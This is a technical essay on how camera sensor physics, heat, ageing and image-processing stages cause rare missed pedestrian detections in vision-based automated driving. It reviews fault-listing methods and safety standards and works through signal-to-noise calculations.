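# Camera hardware imperfections and rare detection failures in vision-based automated driving

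## How a driving camera produces a detection

A vision-based driving system is an automated driving or driver-assistance system that relies wholly or mainly on cameras to perceive the road. Software called a detector searches each image for pedestrians, vehicles and other objects, and the car steers and brakes based on the detector's output. That output depends on the camera as well as the street, and a camera changes with heat and age.

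Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk in front of two cars of the same model, in the same light and running identical software. One car is new and its camera is cool. The other is ten years old, and its camera has sat behind a sun-heated windscreen all afternoon. Anyone looking at either image would see a person, although the older car's image is grainier and slightly off in colour. The new car's detector finds the pedestrian, but the older car's detector misses them. The case is hypothetical, but ordinary camera physics and detector design are enough to produce it.

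### From the street to the raw image

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into lens, camera body, colour filter, image sensor and image signal processor (ISP). The lens forms a picture of the street on the sensor. According to *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021), the quality of the lens limits the detail in the image just as the number of pixels does, so adding pixels behind a poor lens adds little detail.

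Silicon pixels measure the amount of light but not its colour, so a mosaic of tiny filters, called the colour filter array, covers the sensor. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue, and each pixel measures only the colour its filter lets through. Carmakers can choose between designs. For example, the automotive sensor simulated in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) comes in monochrome, Bayer and RCCC versions. In the RCCC version, three of every four pixels have a clear filter and the fourth has a red one. The clear filters let in more light but don't separate colours.

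Behind its filter, each pixel converts a share of the arriving photons into electrons and collects them during the exposure. Circuits on the chip turn the collected charge into a voltage, amplify it and digitise it. The resulting grid of numbers, before any processing, is the raw image.

### What one pixel records

A simple model covers most of what matters about a single pixel:

recorded value = gain × (photoelectrons + dark electrons) + read noise + fixed offset

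Photoelectrons are the ones that light has released. Dark electrons are the ones that heat has released, and the pixel cannot tell the two apart. The rate at which heat releases them is the dark current, which climbs steeply with temperature. Gain is the number of digital steps per electron. Read noise is the random error that the circuits add at each readout. The fixed offset, or black level, is a pedestal that keeps random dips in a dark pixel from hitting zero. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, write much the same model as y = gx + b + ε, with x for the electrons, b for the black level and ε for the read noise. (Usage varies: Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, count the noise from dark current as part of read noise. The two are separate here because only one of them responds strongly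 to heat.)

Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect pixel would give a noisy reading. This randomness is called shot noise. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. At an average of 10,000 electrons, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the signal, while at 100 electrons it is 10, or 10%. Dark electrons also appear at random and add their own shot noise.

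The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the part of the reading that comes from light, divided by the standard deviation of the whole reading. The camera-measurement standard of the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), derives it by adding up the variances of the separate noise sources. Leaving out the small rounding error of digitisation, with N photoelectrons, D dark electrons and a read noise of r electrons, the result is

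$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + D + r^2}}$$

For illustration, suppose the pedestrian's dark coat yields 40 photoelectrons per pixel and both cameras have a read noise of 3 electrons. The cool camera adds 2 dark electrons, so its SNR is 40/√51, or about 5.6. The hot camera adds 100, which lowers its SNR to 40/√149, or about 3.3. Subtracting the average dark signal afterwards corrects the brightness but does not remove the random variation. In daylight, at 10,000 photoelectrons per pixel, the same heat would lower the SNR only from 99.9 to 99.5.

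This is why dusk and night are hard for a driving camera. Gilroy (2016), in *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, warns that noise can dominate the image in low light and make a safety system less effective. He also notes that the demand for more pixels on a chip of the same size reduces low-light performance, because smaller pixels catch fewer photons.

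The formula describes one pixel, but pixels differ. Some have a higher dark current, and some respond more strongly to light. These differences stay in the same place from frame to frame and are usually called fixed-pattern noise. (EMVA finds the name misleading, because noise should vary in time, and prefers "nonuniformity".) Averaging successive frames reduces shot noise and read noise but does not reduce fixed-pattern noise.

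Konnik and Welsh put the typical pixel-to-pixel spread in dark signal at 10% to 40% of its mean. That is less than one electron for the cool camera above and 10 to 40 electrons for the hot one, and 40 electrons is as large as the entire signal from the coat. Part of the pattern can also appear as stripes, because the pixels in a column share an amplifier and no two amplifiers match exactly.

### From the raw image to the colour image

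The image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into the colour image that the detector receives. It does this in stages, and their order varies between manufacturers.

Black-level subtraction removes the fixed offset, so that zero again means no light. It has to be accurate because later stages multiply any remaining error. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) shows this on a very dark raw image from a Sony camera. Multiplying the image by 200 brought it up to normal brightness, but it also turned an error of one digital step into an error of 200. The brightened image had strong noise and a pronounced colour shift. The shift disappeared once the software estimated and subtracted the black-level error in each of the four colour channels.

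Defective-pixel correction replaces the values of known or suspected bad pixels with values computed from their neighbours. Demosaicing then uses neighbouring pixels to fill in the two colours that each pixel did not measure. A bad pixel that the correction misses therefore causes errors in the pixels around it.

White balance scales the colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral under the light of the scene. The camera first has to estimate the light's colour, and this estimate can be wrong.

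Noise reduction smooths out random variation, but it is hard to do this without also smoothing away detail, such as a pedestrian 100 metres away who may be only a few dozen pixels tall.

Tone mapping compresses the wide brightness range of the scene into the narrower range of an ordinary image. *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes a conventional chain that ends with 8 bits, or 256 levels, per colour. Automotive sensors can deliver far more levels. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, tested their method partly on 24-bit raw images from a Sony IMX490. The detector cannot recover any contrast between the coat and the road that tone mapping compresses into a single level.

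Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so errors can accumulate, a problem identified in earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite. Engineers have traditionally tuned ISPs for human viewers, but *VisionISP* (Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the best image for a person is not always the best for computer vision. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) also describes many ISP operations as favouring image quality over machine performance.

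### From the colour image to a reported pedestrian

Modern detectors are neural networks. For each image, the network outputs candidate objects, each with a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system then reports the candidates that score above a detection threshold and drops the rest. If the threshold is 0.50 and a pedestrian scores 0.56 through the cool camera and 0.46 through the hot one, only the car with the cool camera reports the pedestrian, although the network produced a candidate in both images.

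With a lower threshold, the system would have reported that pedestrian, but it would also have raised more false alarms and braked more often for shadows. False alarms and missed objects are both misdetections. In this case, the dangerous kind is the missed object, a real object that the system fails to report.

One missed frame seldom matters much, because most systems track objects over time. A tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object should appear in the next frame, and matches new detections to these predictions. If no detection matches, the tracker relies on prediction alone for a limited number of frames before dropping the object. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre per frame, so a short gap has little effect.

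Tracking works well against independent misses. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. But a hot sensor stays hot for minutes, and a wrong white balance may last as long as the street lighting that caused it. The resulting misses share a cause and come in runs, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If the detector has missed a pedestrian from the start, the tracker has no earlier detection to carry forward. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during half a second of missed detections.

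### Scoring a detector

The standard measure of a detector's quality is average precision (AP). To calculate it, testers run the detector on images in which people have marked the real objects. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the marked box by a required amount. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP summarizes this tradeoff in one number, roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes or over stricter and looser overlap requirements.

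Pais and colleagues used these measures to study person detection in low light. They first tested a detector trained on raw images on real photographs from a Sony A7M3, grouping the people in them by how many electrons per pixel each had produced. Performance was roughly flat across the groups, but this is weak evidence about performance in the dark because fewer than 100 of the 9,650 person instances in the test set averaged below 100 electrons per pixel.

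They then artificially darkened 500 brightly lit examples, adding noise to match the sensor's. As the light fell from 1,000 electrons to 10, mAP dropped from 30% to 10% or less, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found no people. These figures are for a general-purpose camera with fixed gain, so they do not apply directly to a car. There is some reason to trust the method, because in a separate comparison the detector scored about equally on real and artificial dark images, except where the overlap requirement was strict.

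The flat curve on real photographs is a reason to be cautious about test sets. AP is also poorly suited to finding rare failures because it averages over many objects and thresholds, while a car uses one threshold and encounters pedestrians one at a time. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, missing one more lowers recall by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with other sensors

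How much a missed object matters depends on what other sensors the car carries. Tesla is the best-known maker of vision-based systems. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

Waymo, its main rival there, uses sensor fusion, combining data from cameras and other sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Waymo (2024) announced that its sixth-generation system would have 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* reports that General Motors is also combining all three for the automated driving it plans for 2028.

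Waymo's case against relying on cameras alone is about rare failures. Its compute lead, Daniel Rosenband, argued at the Hot Chips conference that a camera-only system can give good results early but struggles to get from 99.9% to 99.99% (ASCII.jp, *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー*, 2026). He was speaking for a competitor of Tesla, and his argument is not a measurement of Tesla's cars. Camera quality still matters in a car that combines cameras with other sensors. A lidar can register a pedestrian whom the camera has missed, but the colour of a traffic light still has to come from a camera. Waymo's own cameras have a 17-megapixel sensor that gives "thermally stable" images, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, so heat is evidently a concern for its engineers too.

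### What the engineer has to find

A camera imperfection is any departure of the lens, the image sensor or the in-camera processing from its ideal behaviour. Ceccarelli and Secci separate failures that leave no image from failures that alter the image. A car can recognise a missing image at once. Imperfections that leave the image looking usable but change what the detector reports are harder to find.

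An engineer cannot tell which imperfections affect a detector just by looking at the images. EMVA observes that people usually work well with images in which some pixels behave oddly, while some algorithms suffer from them. An image can also look poor to a person without impairing the detector. To find out, the engineer has to run the same detector on the same scene with and without the imperfection, and compare the confidence scores as well as the reported detections. A drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.55 does not change what the detector reports, but it leaves very little margin for the next pedestrian.

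## Listing what can go wrong in the camera

Engineers can only test a detector against imperfections they have listed, so any that are missing from the list will be missing from every later test. There are three published ways to list imperfections in vehicle cameras. One goes through the camera's components, another sorts the sources of variation that disturb the image, and the most recent sorts faults by origin. A hot, ageing camera with a wrong white balance is classified differently in each, and some parts of the problem are missing from all three.

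### Going through the components

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists how each component could fail, what would cause each failure and what effects it would have. The engineer then ranks the failures by risk, which combines probability and severity, and deals with the riskiest first.

Ceccarelli and Secci listed 26 failures of a car's front camera and checked the list against the literature. In their view, few or no earlier works had tried to compile a realistic and complete set of accidental image alterations. For each failure, they recorded the component, its input and output, and whether the camera delivers an altered image or none. In banding, for example, light enters the image sensor and a raw image with parallel stripes comes out. When the ISP stops responding, a raw image goes in and nothing comes out.

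The entry for heat is less specific. Ceccarelli and Secci write that extreme heat could evaporate the lubricant of moving parts, so that zoom or focus stops working. Many driving cameras have a fixed lens with nothing to lubricate. The entry does not mention dark current. It refers to all the other failures for the effect on the image, because heat could alter the image in many ways. When Ceccarelli and Secci later generated altered images to test detectors, they left heat out, along with salt water and sand, because its effect was not clearly determined.

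The six ISP entries all describe functions that do not run or do not finish, such as missing demosaicing or incomplete noise reduction. None covers an ISP that completes white balance but sets it incorrectly. The list does not mention white balance at all, or ageing as such, although it includes dead pixels and corrosion.

Ceccarelli and Secci also left out the risk ranking, because they had no data for credible ratings. Such data are scarce because most carmakers do not publish their test results, as Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*. One compilation they examined uses a radar figure from 1954, and its failure probabilities for cameras and lidars are values described as arbitrary in the publication they come from.

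Richter and colleagues' own estimate for a combined lidar and camera system is hardly more reliable. In an experiment with a small lidar and webcams, the system reached an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds, which they convert to 0.114 failures per hour. The conversion treats the remaining 0.84% as the chance of failing once in 267 seconds. If 0.84% is instead the share of frames that the system got wrong, it got about 67 frames wrong, or about 900 per hour. The two readings differ by a factor of about 8,000, so I expect the first real measurement to change any risk ranking based on either.

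### Sorting the sources of variation

A parameter diagram, or P-diagram, shows a system as a box with an input and an intended output. Around the box, the engineer lists "noise factors", which are things that make the output vary and that the designer cannot fully control. "Noise" here includes more than image noise, so a scratched lens is also a noise factor.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, adapted a framework for lidar and classified 30 noise factors for car cameras. The factors fall into five groups:

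- Piece-to-piece variation covers differences between cameras of the same model, such as a slightly misaligned lens.
- Change over time covers ageing electronics and mountings that vibration has loosened.
- Usage covers scratches, dirt and a sensor that someone has knocked out of place.
- Environment covers outside conditions such as extreme temperature.
- System interactions covers effects of the rest of the car, such as the curve of the windscreen or an unstable power supply.

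The system-interactions group covers problems that are easy to miss when examining the camera alone. For example, a camera that performs well on a clean laboratory power supply may do worse in the car. Gilroy developed an automated test that exposes an image sensor to electrical noise of many frequencies on its power supply, and paired it with a measure of row noise, which makes whole rows of pixels too bright or too dark.

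The engineer then traces each factor to one or more of four outputs: frame rate, pixel intensity, pixel position and dropped frames. For example, heat changes pixel intensity, and a loose mounting changes pixel position. The heat entry in the FMEA lacked this link to the image. Once a factor's effect on the image is known, a tester can reproduce the factor.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) turns the diagram into safety requirements. Its table has 22 factors, each with two or three states. Dark current variability, for instance, is either normal or high. The table leaves out factors that affect only frame rate or dropped frames, because these do not change the content of an image. That makes sense for a detector that works on single images, but a tracker also receives no detections during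 a run of dropped frames.

Next, they list every possible combination of states within each group and remove the contradictory ones. This leaves 72 combinations for piece-to-piece variation, 36 for change over time, 108 for usage, 12 for environment and 24 for system interactions. But a single situation can involve several groups, as with a hot, old camera that has an unusually high dark current. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million situations (72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24). Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that the approach has a scaling problem and leave identifying the critical situations to future work.

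Each combination then sets the conditions under which a performance requirement must be met. In one example, the car is 50 metres from a crossing, and the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in a given row of the table. The first row describes a camera without degradation, and later rows add a scratch, a knock or dirt.

This ties every requirement to a stated camera condition, which is a real improvement on asking a detector to be "robust". It is not yet something a tester can pass or fail. The example does not give the share of pedestrians that the detector may miss, and "high" dark current has no value in electrons. One of the state definitions is also circular. A "high" level of lens scratching is one that impairs object detection, so a requirement that the detector keep working at that level contradicts the definition.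 The states need physical limits that do not depend on the detector. (The paper is a position paper, and the expert consultation it describes is illustrative.)

### Sorting by origin

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) is the newest list and covers lidar and radar as well as cameras. It sorts faults in exteroceptive sensors, which observe the world outside the car, into five categories. Hardware faults are physical damage, wear or electrical malfunction. Environmental faults are caused by outside conditions such as fog or glare. Calibration faults are errors in the parameters that describe the sensor's geometry or its response to light. Software faults arise in the sensor's own processing, before the data reaches the detector. Synergistic faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses.

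The list groups imperfections by root cause, and one phenomenon can appear twice if it acts in two ways. Thermal stress, for example, can deform a part, which is a hardware fault, or make the calibration drift over the years.

Sorting faults by origin helps in choosing a remedy, since a corroded seal and a programming error need different repairs, but it is less useful for combinations of faults. Possenti and colleagues derived their synergistic faults by combining single faults on paper, so a combination on their list may not occur on the road. The list also cannot be used to tell which combinations are missing. For example, it does not include a hot sensor at dusk.

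The three lists treat heat, ageing and white balance as follows.

| Imperfection | FMEA | P-diagram | Sorting by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Lens and camera body; lubricant evaporates | Extreme temperature under environment; dark current variability under piece-to-piece variation | Overheating under hardware; lubricant evaporates |
| Ageing | No entry of its own | Ageing of electronics and degradation of the lens, under change over time | A cause of hardware and calibration faults |
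| White balance | No entry | No entry by name; closest is image signal processing, under piece-to-piece variation | White balance error under calibration, located in the ISP |

The taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues includes the same lubricant mechanism as the FMEA and takes it from Ceccarelli and Secci's earlier work. Of the three lists, only the P-diagram names dark current, which it treats as a difference between one camera and another. Dark current also depends on temperature, but the diagram lists temperature in another group. An engineer who merged all three lists would therefore have temperature and dark current on separate lines and would still have to connect them.

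The entry for white balance comes from FADE, a 2025 framework for testing driving systems with injected faults. Possenti and colleagues describe the fault as an incorrect calibration of the colour gains, and they classify it separately from most other ISP errors, which they place under software. This distinction is defensible if the factory stored the wrong gains, but it does not fit an ISP that has correct gains and processes the orange light of a street lamp as the colour of a wall.

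A wrong white balance is also easy to confuse with a defect in the colour filter, because both tint the picture. Engineers can use the raw image to tell them apart, since a faulty filter changes the raw values, while a wrong white balance changes only the ISP's output. This is difficult if they keep only the finished colour images.

### Malfunction or insufficiency

An entry's place in the list matters because two safety standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It describes a chain of three events. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. It may show up as an error, a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, when the component no longer does what its designers intended.

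ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies, which can arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera in fog can work as designed and still deliver an image in which the detector finds nobody. The standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. Possenti and colleagues use the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, the first full edition, which replaced a preliminary specification from 2019.

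They assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental faults to ISO 21448, with synergistic faults falling between the two. They call this assignment indicative. They also use "fault" more loosely than ISO 26262 does, counting fog as a fault.

Suppose a sensor is running at 85 °C and its data sheet permits 105 °C. Its dark current is high but within the specified limit. Nothing about it is abnormal, so it has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262. If the extra noise causes the detector to miss a pedestrian, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which expressly includes insufficient performance of electronic parts.

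The standards cover this case in principle, but in practice both responsible teams can miss it. The hardware team checks the sensor against its data sheet, finds it within limits and closes the entry. The team responsible for ISO 21448 looks for triggering conditions in the outside world, such as fog and low sun, and assumes that the camera is in order. The indicative assignment makes this more likely, because it classes overheating as a hardware fault, and hardware faults fall under ISO 26262.

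Ageing also makes the boundary awkward. Suppose the data sheet allows 100 dark electrons per exposure and the camera's figure rises from 99 to 101 over a year. The case has moved from one standard to the other, although the detector receives practically the same image. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that miscalibration through ageing may similarly fall under either standard, depending on the analysis. For white balance, wrongly stored gains would be a fault, and a correctly working estimator that misjudges a street lamp would be an insufficiency. The safest course is to analyse the effect on the detector before settling the standard.

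Neither standard specifies how to measure the quality of a camera image. P2020, a project of the engineering association IEEE, aims to give carmakers and camera suppliers common measures and test methods for image quality, so that figures from different suppliers are comparable. The letter P marks a draft IEEE standard and is dropped on approval, so a supply contract should cite the exact number and year of the document it relies on. For specific noise factors, TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) reviews existing test methods for car cameras and describes the development of new laboratory methods.

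### One line from cause to requirement

A useful entry in the analysis connects a cause to something a tester can measure. The entry below covers the hot camera from the earlier dusk example and uses the same illustrative figures.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Sun on a parked car heats the sensor to 85 °C, within its specification |
| Mechanism | Dark signal rises from 2 to 100 electrons per pixel in each exposure |
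| Change in the image | SNR on a dark coat falls from 5.6 to 3.3, and the fixed pattern grows |
| Possible misdetection | The pedestrian's confidence score drops below the threshold: a missed object |
| Existing safeguard | Black-level subtraction and noise reduction in the ISP |
| Measurable requirement | A limit on dark signal at 85 °C, and a limit on missed pedestrians at that temperature |

As described earlier, both safeguards are limited because subtraction does not remove random variation and noise reduction can remove detail. For heat, Ceccarelli and Secci point to commercial cameras that meet a military standard for extreme temperatures. These cameras will keep working in the heat, but their dark current may not be low.

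To set the limit on dark signal, the engineer needs to know how much noise the detector tolerates. Suppose that tests have shown it to find pedestrians reliably as long as the SNR on the coat is at least 4. With the same 40 photoelectrons and read noise of 3 electrons, and with D dark electrons, the condition is

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{40 + D + 3^2}} \ge 4$$

The square root may therefore be no larger than 10, which allows D to reach 51 electrons.

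That limit is too generous, because it ignores the fixed pattern. If the dark signal varies from pixel to pixel by a fraction p of its average, the pattern adds a variance of (pD)² across the image:

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{49 + D + (pD)^2}} \ge 4$$

A spread of 10% lowers the limit on D from 51 electrons to 37. A spread of 40%, the top of the typical range that Konnik and Welsh give, lowers it to 15. A camera could therefore meet a requirement that limits only the average dark signal and still have more than three times the acceptable amount. The requirement has to limit the spread as well, measured after any correction the ISP applies.

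The example camera, at 100 electrons, fails in every case. Even if the ISP removed the fixed pattern perfectly, the dark signal would still be about twice the limit. The engineer would have to cool the sensor, choose one with less dark current, or restrict the driving function while the camera is hot.

The second requirement concerns the detector and can add numbers to the example from Shahbeigi and colleagues. At 50 metres from a crossing, at a stated light level and a sensor temperature of 85 °C, the detector must report at least a stated share of pedestrians in dark clothing, and that share must be no more than, say, one percentage point lower than at 25 °C. The supplier can check the limit on dark signal with the sensor alone, in complete darkness. Checking the limit on missed pedestrians requires the whole chain from lens to detector, and a camera that passes the first test may still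 fail the second if its ISP smooths away the dark clothing.

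## Measuring what heat does to the image

A supplier may quote a sensor's dark current at 25 °C, while the engineer needs to limit it at 85 °C. To convert one figure into the other, the engineer must know how fast dark current rises with temperature, which differs between sensors and even between pixels on one sensor. Heat also moves the lens out of focus, which blurs the image even in full daylight, when dark current hardly matters.

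### Why dark current climbs so steeply

The atoms in a silicon crystal vibrate, and occasionally the vibration frees an electron, which the pixel then collects. The energy this takes is the activation energy, E. The dark current follows the Arrhenius relation, which describes many processes that heat sets off:

$$I_{\mathrm{dark}} = I_0 \, \exp\left(-\frac{E}{kT}\right)$$

T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin) and I₀ is roughly constant for a given pixel. At 25 °C, kT is about 0.026 eV. Freeing an electron in pure silicon takes about 1.1 eV, or 43 times as much. Very few electrons get that much energy, but a small rise in temperature sharply increases the number that do.

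The activation energy depends on where the electrons come from. Ülkü, Potztal and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Dark Current in Photodiodes*, explain that a value near 1.1 eV indicates diffusion, in which electrons freed in the surrounding silicon move into the light-collecting region. A value near half that indicates defects in the crystal, which let electrons gain the energy in two steps, each needing about half as much.

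The temperature rise that doubles the dark current is approximately

$$\Delta T_{\text{double}} \approx \frac{kT^2 \ln 2}{E}$$

For 1.1 eV, this gives a doubling interval of 4.8 °C at room temperature and 6.3 °C at 67 °C. For 0.55 eV, the intervals are twice as long. A single doubling interval is therefore an approximation that works over a limited temperature range.

Measured intervals for CMOS sensors, the type in most current cameras, are mostly between 6 and 8 °C. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) reports a manufacturer's figure of 7.2 °C for one recent sensor. The imager in *Multispectral CCD-in-CMOS Time Delay Integration imager for high resolution Earth observation* (2021) had an interval of 8.3 °C. Konnik and Welsh give 6 to 8 °C as a general range.

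Abarca and Theuwissen (2023), in *A CMOS Image Sensor Dark Current Compensation Using In-Pixel Temperature Sensors*, found that dark current rises much faster with temperature when the sensor is warm. They measured a test chip in an oven from −40 °C to 90 °C in steps of 10 °C. Their fitted curve for the warm range rises by a factor of e^0.11 per degree, doubling every 6.3 °C. Below 30 °C, where electrons from defects dominated, the dark current took about 41 °C to double.

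Two of the readings, 15 electrons per second at 0 °C and 248 at 50 °C, imply that the dark signal doubles about every 12 °C. Extending that trend to 90 °C gives about 2,300 electrons per second, whereas the fitted curve gives about 17,000. Extrapolating from measurements at room temperature and below can therefore badly underestimate the dark signal in a hot camera. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) found that most of the dark signal below 0 °C came from the glow of the sensor's amplifiers, which depends only weakly on temperature.

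Baseline dark current also varies widely between sensors. The GIGAPYX sensor had a median dark current of 35 electrons per second at 35 °C, while the Earth-observation imager had 10,200 at room temperature. The two differ in design and purpose, and neither is a car camera. But a factor of almost 300 is about eight doublings, so the choice of sensor can affect dark current as much as 50 or 60 °C of heating.

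### What the extra electrons do to a dim object

If a sensor produces 10 dark electrons per second in each pixel at 25 °C, and the rate doubles every 7 °C, it produces 640 per second at 67 °C, after six doublings. In a 20-millisecond exposure, each pixel collects 12.8 dark electrons at 67 °C, compared with 0.2 at 25 °C.

If a dim object yields 20 photoelectrons per pixel and the read noise is 2 electrons, the SNR is

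$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20 + 0.2 + 2^2}} \approx 4.1 \quad \text{at 25 °C, and} \quad \frac{20}{\sqrt{20 + 12.8 + 2^2}} \approx 3.3 \quad \text{at 67 °C}$$

A 64-fold increase in dark current reduced the SNR by only a fifth. The result is moderately sensitive to the doubling interval. The hot SNR would be 3.0 if dark current doubled every 6.3 °C and 3.6 if it doubled every 8.3 °C.

The loss depends much more on how dark the object is:

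| Photoelectrons per pixel | SNR at 25 °C | SNR at 67 °C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 200 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 3% |

At 85 °C the same sensor would collect about 76 dark electrons per exposure, close to the 100 assumed in the earlier dusk example. Some sensors collect far fewer. In *Fully Depleted, Trench-Pinned Photo Gate for CMOS Image Sensor Applications*, Roy, Suler and colleagues (2020) measured a conventional pixel design that typically produced 17 electrons per second at 60 °C. If that rate doubled every 7 °C, it would reach about 200 per second at 85 °C, or 4 electrons in 20 milliseconds, and the average dark signal would hardly matter.

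Heat can affect brighter objects as well as dark ones. When a pixel fills up, many automotive sensors collect the overflowing charge in a second store to extend their brightness range, and this store has its own dark current. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes such a sensor, which the team developed at the chip maker ON Semiconductor. Its weak point is the brightness at which it switches between the two stores. Above 80 °C, fixed differences between pixels became the largest source of noise there, well ahead of the random noise from dark current.

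Changes in manufacturing reduced these differences about 28-fold. The sensor's SNR at the switching points then stayed above 25 decibels at 100 °C, so the signal was at least 18 times the noise. In a comparison image with an SNR of 20 decibels, or 10 to 1, the white panel of a clock looked poor. A heat test that includes only darkness and dim objects would miss this problem.

Oh and colleagues also found that heat shifts colour slightly, because it raises sensitivity to red light more than to blue. The colour error on a standard chart grew from 10.2 at room temperature to 11.2 with the chip at 120 °C. They judged the tint hard to see and expected automatic white balance to remove it. That seems reasonable for a human viewer, but it adds one more correction to the white balance step.

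### The hottest pixels

A hot pixel's high dark current usually comes from a defect, such as a metal impurity or damage to the crystal. A strong electric field nearby can make the defect release electrons more easily. Because defects lower the activation energy, a hot pixel's dark current tends to rise by a smaller factor with temperature than that of its neighbours.

Roy and colleagues measured this directly in a new pixel design. It collects holes, the positive counterparts of electrons, but the principle is the same. Normal pixels had a dark current of about 4.5 holes per second at 60 °C and an activation energy of around 1.1 eV. Outliers, with dark currents of about 100 holes per second or more, had an activation energy near 0.8 eV. *A megapixel time-gated SPAD image sensor for 2D and 3D imaging applications* (2019) reports a similar division in a sensor that counts single photons. About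 80% of its pixels had an activation energy of 1.1 eV, and the noisiest 20% had values between 0.55 and 1.1 eV.

Heat makes hot pixels more of a problem for imaging a dim object, even though the dark current of other pixels grows by a larger factor. Suppose one pixel in the example sensor produces 500 electrons per second at 25 °C, 50 times the average. If its activation energy is 0.8/1.1 of the average pixel's, its dark current doubles every 9.6 °C instead of every 7 °C. At 67 °C it produces about 10,000 electrons per second, only 16 times the average. But in a 20-millisecond exposure, its dark signal has grown from 10 electrons to about 200, while the object's signal is 20 electrons.

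Even if the camera subtracted exactly 200 electrons from every reading, the pixel's SNR would be only 20/√(20 + 200 + 4), or about 1.3. Defective-pixel correction would work better.

The distribution of dark current across all pixels matters, as well as the few extreme ones. Roy and colleagues found that dark current in the conventional design varied between pixels with a standard deviation of about 1,000 electrons per second at 100 °C. That is 20 electrons in a 20-millisecond exposure, as much as the signal from the dim object. For the new design, the standard deviation was about 200 holes per second, or 4 per exposure.

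#### What the statistical models found

In *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors*, Forcina and Carbone (2018) sorted pixels by behaviour instead of choosing a cut-off in advance. They took dark exposures of up to 600 seconds with a cooled astronomical camera at −10, 0 and 10 °C. They assumed that the pixels belonged to a few hidden groups, and estimated the size and behaviour of each group by fitting a mixture model to 100,000 randomly chosen pixels.

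Three groups of pixels fit the data reasonably well. About 98.5% of the pixels were ordinary, about 1.3% were moderately hot and 0.19% were very hot. The 0.19% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports only about 19 very hot pixels, and 0.19% of 100,000 pixels is 190. The camera has a CCD sensor, an older type than CMOS, so these shares may not apply to car cameras.

Two other results are more useful. No simple formula for the combined effect of temperature and exposure time fitted the data, mainly because the hot groups behaved differently from the ordinary one. Within each group, however, a pixel somewhat brighter than its neighbours when cold stayed brighter when warm, and the difference grew. Forcina and Carbone compared further images at 8 °C and 12 °C and found that the readings in one set predicted those in the other well.

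Jia, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Mitigating Dark Current Noise and Bad Pixels*, applied a mixture model to CMOS cameras on a small satellite. These cameras resemble a driving camera in that they have no active cooling and heat up as they run, from −20 °C to 30 °C. The researchers sorted the pixels into 10 groups and fitted a separate dark-current curve to each. They masked about 50,000 bad pixels, 1.2% of the sensor. One of these fluctuated at random while the camera was cool and then stuck at a constant value once it was warm, so a cold test could not have predicted its behaviour when warm.

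The satellite cameras had no thermometer on the chip, so the researchers used the number of frames since switch-on as a stand-in for temperature. Their curves are therefore a weak test of the Arrhenius relation, but they do show that the software found fewer stars as the camera warmed, and that the drop was largest for faint stars.

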